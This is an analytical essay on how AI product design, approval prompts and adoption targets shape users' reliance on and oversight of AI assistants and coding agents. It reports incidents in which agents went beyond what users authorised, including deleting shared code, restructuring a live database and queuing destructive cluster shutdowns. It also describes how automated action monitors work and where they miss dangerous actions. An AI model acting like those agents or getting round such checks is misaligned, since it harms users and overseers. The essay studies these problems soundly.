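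Both cases depended on a numerical claim that could be checked against evidence. Descriptions like "trusted" or "expert-level" give investigators much less to test, but they may lower the error rate a buyer expects just as much. If authorities pursue only numerical claims, vendors may switch to vaguer ones, leaving buyers with less information. The Texas settlement partly avoids this problem because it also requires Pieces to disclose harmful uses, regardless of what it advertises.

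Vendors are often more cautious in their terms of use than in their advertising. Microsoft has promoted Copilot as an everyday AI companion, but the consumer terms that took effect in October 2025 state that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and tell users not to rely on it for important advice. These terms do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold to businesses. When the wording attracted attention in April 2026, Microsoft told PCMag that this was legacy language that no longer reflected how people used Copilot, and that the company would change it.

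Microsoft's explanation is plausible, since companies often leave old clauses in their terms. But the clause also served Microsoft's interests while it was there. Users who saw only the advertising had no reason to expect more errors, while Microsoft could point to the warning if someone relied on a wrong answer. A warning in the terms also helps users even less than one under the answer, because they are unlikely to see it when they are deciding whether to check an answer.

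## Design features that make users check, and what they cost

When a bookkeeper is about to pay a supplier using a total from an AI assistant, she is looking at the assistant's screen, not thinking about its terms of use. The vendor can design that screen to make checking easier. It can link the total to the invoice lines it came from, highlight figures that contradict each other, or have software redo the addition and alert her only if the results differ. The vendor can also make her pause by delaying the answer, asking for her own estimate first, or requiring her to answer a question before she can accept the total.

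When checking takes less effort, it is worth doing at a lower error rate, so even users who think the assistant is rarely wrong may keep checking. A compulsory stop doesn't make checking any easier. It makes users wait, whether or not they want to, in the hope that they will spend the time thinking.

### Making people stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one also gave a confidence score when the AI was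 unsure. Three forcing designs held the suggestion back until participants clicked to see it, waited 30 seconds, or gave their own answer, which they could then change.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

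Forcing did not improve results overall. Participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the improvement on those should have raised the overall score by almost five points. Judging by the averages, participants did worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Some were probably rejecting good suggestions.

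Participants also rated the statement "I would like to use this system frequently" on a five-point scale. The forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78. Trust was also slightly lower with forcing, but neither gap was statistically significant. Participants did, however, find the forcing designs significantly more complex, and those who liked and trusted their design most did worst when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But trusting people may both enjoy a product more and check it less, whatever its design, which could explain part of the correlation.

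The half of participants who most enjoyed mental effort gained the most from forcing, but they were also the ones it put off. Their wish to use the system often fell significantly, from 3.75 to 3.44, as did their trust in it, from 3.89 to 3.56.

This matters to vendors because a question about frequent use measures nearly the same thing as a return rate. A vendor that tested both kinds of design on its users and kept the one they preferred would probably drop the forcing design. Its ratings and return rates would not show the extra wrong suggestions that people then accepted, because users rate a product and return to it based on what they notice. Buçinca and colleagues warn that products with forcing designs may win fewer users.

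### What a delay costs

Making users wait can reduce how much they use a product. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Congestion at the model providers slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange cut the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, or roughly 6% of the usual rate. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of waits. The votes did not detectably change, so a vendor would need to track engagement, not just preferences between answers, to see the effect.

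A delay may also fail to make people think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants described how waiting for a chatbot had affected them. About 31% of the responses attributed the delay to the AI thinking, which led some people to expect a better answer. Fewer than 4% described it as useful time for reflection or planning. Chen and colleagues report that people in the same experiment who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited nine or twenty. Buçinca's participants had a photograph to study during the wait and could form their own view. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic may have nothing to work on while she waits, and may just trust the answer more.

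### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two common additions to an AI answer in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*: an explanation and a list of links to sources. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave them advice that was right half the time. The last column averages the results for right and wrong advice.

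| What came with Theta's answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants with no extra help found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones. Explanations made participants follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often. The review by Blanchard and colleagues drew its finding about explanations from this experiment.

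Participants' ratings were a poor guide to these effects. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification in answers with explanations at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A vendor could add explanations and see satisfaction rise without learning whether its users had become better at spotting errors.

Participants rated answers with both sources and explanations more highly than answers with sources alone, but they followed wrong answers more often when they had both. Vendors that removed explanations could still leave users with fewer correct final answers. If the rates in the table held at other levels of accuracy, sources alone would produce more correct final answers only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times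 as much harm as rejecting a right one. Providing both may therefore serve users better on low-stakes questions.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Opening sources was associated with about an extra minute per question. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference in accuracy. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every product.

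Putting the evidence on the same screen as the answer removes some of the effort of checking. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. One click opened the documents behind the verdict in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named this evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, although they used it less when they also had an explanation. The researchers had adjusted the task after a trial run in which people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI, but office workers with a deadline may read it less closely.

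*VArify*, a system for food scientists, combines easier checking with a compulsory stop. It shows the retrieved evidence before revealing the answer, and lets users correct the evidence and generate the answer again (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Some of the six researchers who tried it traced discrepancies back to the evidence, but they could not catch an omission when the missing fact was also outside their own knowledge. Similarly, the bookkeeper could not learn from links to every invoice line that one invoice had never reached the folder.

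Contradictions inside an answer can also alert people. Three of the twelve wrong explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants followed these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers suggest that software could highlight such contradictions, but they did not test this. They also did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, a vendor that trains its model to write more coherent explanations without making it more accurate would remove a clue that helps users notice errors.

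Chatbots have referred to evidence far more often than they have linked to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The AI's message invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of them and contained a web address in 1.33%. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and the saved copies may lack some links that users saw, but missing links seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Vendors could close much of it by adding links, which wouldn't interrupt users.

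### When less reliance is no improvement

Suppose the bookkeeper receives 100 correct totals and 100 wrong ones. These numbers are invented, and a usable product would make far fewer errors. The table compares a general warning with a link to the invoice lines behind each total.

| Design | Right totals accepted | Wrong totals accepted | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90 | 70 | 120 |
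| General warning | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Link to the invoice lines | 90 | 50 | 140 |

The warning and the link each prevent 20 errors, so they would look equally effective in an experiment that counted only accepted errors. But the warning also makes her reject 20 more correct totals. It has made her more suspicious of every total without helping her tell correct ones from wrong ones.

Blanket suspicion looks even worse at a realistic error rate. If 50 totals in 1,000 are wrong and a warning makes her reject an extra fifth of both the wrong and the right totals, she rejects 10 more wrong ones and 190 more right ones. Catching the 10 errors avoids $4,000 in losses, at $400 each. If redoing a rejected total takes $20 of her time, the 200 extra rejections also cost $4,000.

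In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how often people took good and bad advice from an AI. Participants answered a question, saw the AI's advice and answered again. The researchers counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice. Their appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which participants took good advice divided by the rate at which they took bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means they took both equally often.

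The ratio alone can mislead. In the invented example, the warning raises it from 1.29 (90/70) to 1.40 (70/50), although the number of correct decisions stays the same. Looking at both rates is safer.

Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants also received advice from GPT-4o, which was good about as often as it was bad. One group saw the advice unaltered, a second saw it with a sentence reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with the words the model was less sure of highlighted. A fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the conclusion themselves.

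| Version of the advice, LSAT questions | Good advice taken | Bad advice taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting had a similar effect to the invented warning. People took less bad advice but also less good advice, though the drop in good advice was not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and only on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that for unaltered advice twelve times, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars, so one significant result could easily be luck. Reviewed experiments on similar general warnings found weak effects, which is another reason not to build a product around the reminder.

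Participants rated all three altered versions as less helpful than the plain advice. Leaving out the conclusion nearly doubled the relative time they spent on advice about the jars. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than when they chose correctly, so asking users how confident they feel would not reveal these mistakes.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also finds mixed results. Cognitive forcing and deliberation showed some positive effects, but several other interventions had no effect or made reliance less appropriate.

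### Friction that people like

Users do not always dislike being interrupted. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five office-style writing tasks. An AI supplied a plan and a draft for each task, and these contained errors in three of the five. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. A control group did neither.

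According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered them accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes to the plan. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that any of the questions were better than none. In one statistical model, people who answered the questions about assumptions had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, although the raw averages showed the opposite.

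Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance either. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried different versions, only one preferred no questions overall, though interviewees may have wanted to seem thoughtful to the researcher. Buçinca's experiment suggests that a vendor that selects designs by user satisfaction might reject friction that works. Still, these results suggest that it might also keep friction that feels responsible to users but doesn't help them catch errors.

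### How far laboratory tasks resemble paid work

Results from tasks like estimating the jellybeans in a jar may not apply to office work like paying a supplier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that people who write with AI want to work without interruption, so a pause that seems tolerable in a quiz may be much more annoying to someone writing a report. Ghosh and colleagues used the tasks closest to office work and found the least convincing benefit.

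The stakes were also low. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus a bonus of up to 26 cents. People whose jobs depend on an answer have more reason to check it, and they may know their own business well enough to catch errors a stranger would miss. These differences suggest laboratory studies overstate how much people overrely on AI.

Other differences suggest that the studies overstate how well the remedies work. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time in Buçinca's study and 50% of the time in Kim's. People soon find a stop worthwhile if it often comes before an error, but when a product is wrong 5% of the time, 19 stops in 20 interrupt a correct answer. Most participants also used each design for less than an hour. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a fixed reminder over time, as also happens with permission requests from AI agents.

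People may also check sources more when they are being watched. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, where participants thought aloud in front of a researcher, the click rate on sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, but vendors should not assume that customers will check as often as people under observation.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers, gave participants a search engine, recorded their actions, and looked for the misinformation in their finished work. A customer organisation could run a similar test on practice files, with its staff's agreement. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies that directly examined, in real settings, whether people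 notice, check and act on errors from an organisation's AI adviser.

### Where adoption and safety conflict

The bookkeeper example shows why the two kinds of design affect a vendor differently. She believes the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, but the true rate is 5%. As before, the numbers are made up, and comparing the assistant's work with the invoices catches 80% of errors.

| Design | Tasks delegated | User's net benefit | Vendor's margin |
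|---|---|---|---|
| She can skip a $10 comparison, and does | 92 | $3,128 | $46.00 |
| She must make the $10 comparison | 88 | $3,695 | $44.20 |
| Linked invoice lines cut the comparison to $5, and she makes it | 93 | $4,138 | $46.70 |

The compulsory comparison leaves her $567 better off and costs the vendor $1.80. Linking the invoice lines leaves her $1,010 better off and earns the vendor an extra 70 cents. If the true error rate were 2% and she knew it, the compulsory comparison would cost her about $325 and the vendor $1.80, so neither she nor the vendor would want it.

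Links to the exact passage, evidence beside the answer and highlighted contradictions can therefore serve both adoption and safety. Automatic tests that alert users only to problems can too, although a test catches only the errors its designer anticipated. Of these features, sources have the strongest experimental support. Blanchard and colleagues likewise conclude that features that make verification easier have more reliable effects. The vendor still has to pay for accurate links, and it has little commercial reason to do so if links reassure users who never open them.

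Delays, questions users can't skip, and requirements to answer before seeing the AI's answer slow every user down, but only some of these interruptions prevent an error. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. That would cost the vendor less, but the product would have to predict which answers are likely to be wrong and which users would miss the error.

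A vendor could also compare designs in an A/B test with volunteers, planting errors in some practice answers and measuring how often people accepted right and wrong answers under each design. Users might still return less often to the forcing design, but the vendor would know how many caught errors it would give up by choosing the design with more return visits.

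## Approval prompts in AI agents

So far the bookkeeper's assistant has only given her answers to accept or reject. An agent is an AI system that can also act, such as by running commands, editing files, searching an inbox or sending a message. It chooses its own steps towards a goal the user sets. If she asked an agent to settle the supplier's account, it could open the invoices, work out the total and prepare the payment. She would then need to check what it does as well as what it writes.

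Many agents stop before certain actions and ask for permission. These approval prompts can prevent irreversible damage, whereas a forced pause in a chat product gives the user time to think about an answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked before every command and file change, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls deliberately conservative. The company had reason to be careful, since its internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and one that tried to restructure a live database. Both were trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal such actions, because they can leave no trace in it.

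### How approval becomes a habit

A programmer may see dozens or even hundreds of approval prompts a day, most of them for harmless actions, and the resulting decline in attention is called approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the software practitioners who answered the paper's survey questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

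*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the risks is an unlikely explanation.

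Users approve harmful actions partly because the prompts often give them too little information. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and a short command can start a long program whose effects the user can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do.

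Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97% by August. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so these rates don't prove that people had stopped paying attention. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, does not get tired, and it approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

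Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, but only 3% of single permission requests. Users evidently do reject some of what Claude proposes. But part of the gap probably reflects taste, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different approach.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that people had tired of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, so an automated check would add a check where there was none.

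### How the automated check works

Anthropic responded with auto mode, an option released in March. A second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter that errs toward blocking screens each of these actions, and a slower stage rechecks the ones it flags. If an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

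The slower stage makes the product more convenient and somewhat less safe. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the slower stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic may have made the right tradeoff, since users would probably switch off a check that kept getting in their way. Still, the vendor now decides how much danger to accept for a smoother product, a decision the user used to make.

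The 17% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A careful user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully, and that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of important systems.

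*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, tested the early version of the check. It used tasks designed to leave unclear how far the agent could go, and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and the miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team, on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those three plans would follow the next week, which extended the change beyond programmers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode on other plans too, unless a setting changes this.

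### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the check with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that the check let through, so adding their review to the check would have helped very little.

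Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who approved everything without reading may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the test at random.

Fatigue within a session explains only part of the failure, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have already had the habit of clicking through prompts, not understood the commands, or seen little reason to protect a project that was not theirs.

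People working on their own projects would probably stop more dangerous commands than the testers did, but they would have to stop more than six times as many to match the check. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they were being watched.

The choice of commands probably favoured the check, because clearly dangerous commands are easy for software to recognise, whereas some real cases depend on what the user intended. Anthropic also does not report how often the check would have blocked harmless commands in this study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that this check did not block everything.

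No outside team appears to have repeated the study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers the nearest independent comparison. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, who blocked 53.9%. A third group set their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they told the agent to ask and then said yes.

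Yan's participants stopped a far larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions, and their session took about 11 minutes. The two tests measured different things, because some of Yan's extra actions were harmless or even welcome. For example, in the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan's results suggest that people can review actions better than they did in the test that produced the 13.6% figure, at least over a short session with readable prompts.

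These results cannot show whether an automated check should replace the user, because the model in Yan's study could not refuse any action. It referred ten actions to the participants. If it had blocked those ten instead, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the 11 that the task required.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

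Auto mode was still optional, so these users had chosen their mode rather than being assigned one at random. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who writes all his code in auto mode but returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams. Manual sessions could then contain more serious accidents even if the prompts worked well. But auto mode allows longer sessions, which give an agent more chances to do harm, so the comparison could also understate the benefit of auto mode's check.

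The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If, to use invented figures, Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode would remove this doubt.

### What Anthropic gains

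Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because the most enthusiastic programmers may have been the first to adopt it. But removing interruptions very probably lets an agent do more work, and Anthropic earns more from that work when the customer pays usage fees.

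Anthropic did not start the rollout where extra use would pay it most directly. The new default first reached plans that include flat subscriptions, where an extra task adds to Anthropic's computing expenses. API customers, who pay per token, kept manual approval for longer. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing that the check uses. A more convenient product can still bring in revenue through renewals and upgrades.

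Anthropic runs the same risk, since almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, according to staff who spoke to Willison. In one session there, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic would be unlikely to use auto mode on its own training runs if it expected the mode to cause more damage than prompts.

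More work per user can offset the safety gain. If the rates of 6.3% and 2.4% held for all sessions, each session would be 62% less likely to involve serious harm. A user who ran 25% more sessions would still cause about half as much harm as before, but one who ran more than 2.6 times as many would cause more. The Nuro engineer, who usually has three or four sessions running at once, would have passed that point if he used to run only one.

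### Would better prompts have worked as well?

Anthropic compared its check with its existing prompts, but did not test a product that asked less often and explained each request better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives some reason to think such a product could work. It treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget and finds, in a model with no human participants, that asking about everything can be less safe than asking less.

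A prompt about one step can also hide the combined effect of several steps. Suppose the bookkeeper tells an agent to send the firm's auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem with a similar case.

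They had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions with one of four designs. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
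| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it well could have been due to chance. People also rejected slightly more legitimate requests as the prompts became more detailed, but this increase was much smaller than the drop in approvals of forbidden requests.

The best of these prompts takes 33 seconds per decision, so answering it five times in a session would take less than three minutes, but answering it 50 times would take nearly half an hour, which is impractical. A vendor would therefore have to choose carefully when to ask for approval.

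Anthropic already had a fast filter that flagged about 93% of the dangerous actions in its test and only 8.5% of harmless ones, so Claude Code could have asked users about the flagged actions alone. A user who stopped dangerous actions as often as the testers did early in their sessions, 17% of the time, would then have caught about 16% of all the dangerous actions. At the rate for the best prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the user would have caught about 71%. The full automated check caught 83% of the same actions. The 16% and 71% estimates are very rough because they combine experiments with different tasks and dangers. They suggest that asking less often would not have been enough without much clearer prompts, but that the two together might have come fairly close to the automated check.

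Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous actions than people did with the existing prompts, and the study's weaknesses can't easily explain so wide a gap. This doesn't show that automated review is better than the best possible human review, but it does mean that removing friction can make a product safer when the friction has stopped working. The improvement here depended on the automated check, because switching off the prompts without a replacement would have let through even the 13.6% of dangerous actions that people had been stopping.

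### OpenAI's default

OpenAI identified the same problem but chose a different default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the friction of approval harms security because frustrated users turn off restrictions or approve commands they don't understand. OpenAI offers an automated reviewer similar to Anthropic's, but users have to switch it on. *权限* ("Permissions"), from a Chinese version of OpenAI's user guide, recommends starting with human approval for most tasks.

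OpenAI can keep human approval because Codex asks for it less often than Claude Code originally did. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run routine commands without permission, and it asks only to go beyond it, for example to use the internet. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but only three did with the automated reviewer.

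A sandbox prevents some kinds of harm even when no one is paying attention. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub sets a similar limit on its coding agent, which can save work to a separate branch of a project but can't change the main version directly. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes.

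But sandboxes also create friction. Anthropic describes its own as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new ability and many tasks need internet access. OpenAI's staff found even 720 interruptions in 10,000 actions too many. They now use the automated reviewer for most of their work in the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went too far, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

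*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, concludes that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control. OpenAI's default is a partial exception, since the sandbox removes most prompts and leaves the remaining decisions to the user rather than a model. This default could be safer than Anthropic's if people pay more attention to fewer requests, or less safe if they still approve them without checking. OpenAI's announcement gives detailed results for the automated reviewer, but not the share of dangerous requests to act outside the sandbox that users reject.

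## Adoption targets inside customer organisations

A vendor's defaults apply to anyone who opens the product, but employers also influence how much their staff use AI and how carefully. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm buys 50 seats at $25 a month each, or $15,000 a year. At renewal, the director who signed the contract has to show that it was worth the money. More accurate accounts would be good evidence, but they take months to appear and have many causes, whereas the director can immediately see how many staff opened the assistant last week.

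A director who reports an adoption figure has a reason to ask managers to raise it, and the managers then have a reason to press their staff to use the tool. The firm is then trying to increase the same figure as a vendor that depends on renewals or usage fees, although the firm benefits from the extra use only if the work is good.

### From a licence to a target

Vendors often supply the adoption figures. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard shows a customer organisation how many licensed employees are active users, meaning they deliberately used a Copilot feature at least once in the past 28 days. In late 2025 Microsoft began adding benchmarks that compare departments with each other and the organisation with similar companies. The dashboard also converts Copilot actions into estimated hours of assistance, and those hours into money. A summary can therefore add the same amount to these estimates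 whether an employee spends ten minutes checking it or forwards it unread.

Some employers judge staff on their use of AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that the e-commerce company would add questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta has also factored AI use into performance reviews. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald, and Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard tracked how many tokens they used on an internal coding platform.

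Munis (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave top users titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to a May article in Fortune (2026). That is about 700 million tokens per employee, or more than 500 million words, which nobody could read in a month. Most of the tokens probably came from agents rereading the same files, so the ranking was a poor measure of how much finished work anyone produced or how much of it they checked.

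A leaderboard can work like a target even if the employer says it isn't one. Amazon told its staff that token counts would not affect their reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway. Some Amazon employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the leaderboard, including one who did so after managers complained about too little AI use.

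### Why companies dropped the leaderboards

Amazon shut down its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May 2026, and Meta's has also gone. Amazon told employees that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. It also said in a statement that the dashboard "was not a formal or approved tool" (quoted in Halder, *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard After Employees Begin ‘Tokenmaxxing’*). Employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost.

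Cost was a problem elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also introduced limits. Before companies cut back, "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, had raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*).

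High bills led customers to correct their most wasteful targets within months, but cost won't reliably lead them to correct other targets. Under a flat seat licence, a target for weekly active users adds nothing to the customer's bill. Customers' reported reasons for retreating from the wasteful targets were also cost, waste and cheating, not unchecked mistakes. A spending cap can leave people checking as little as before.

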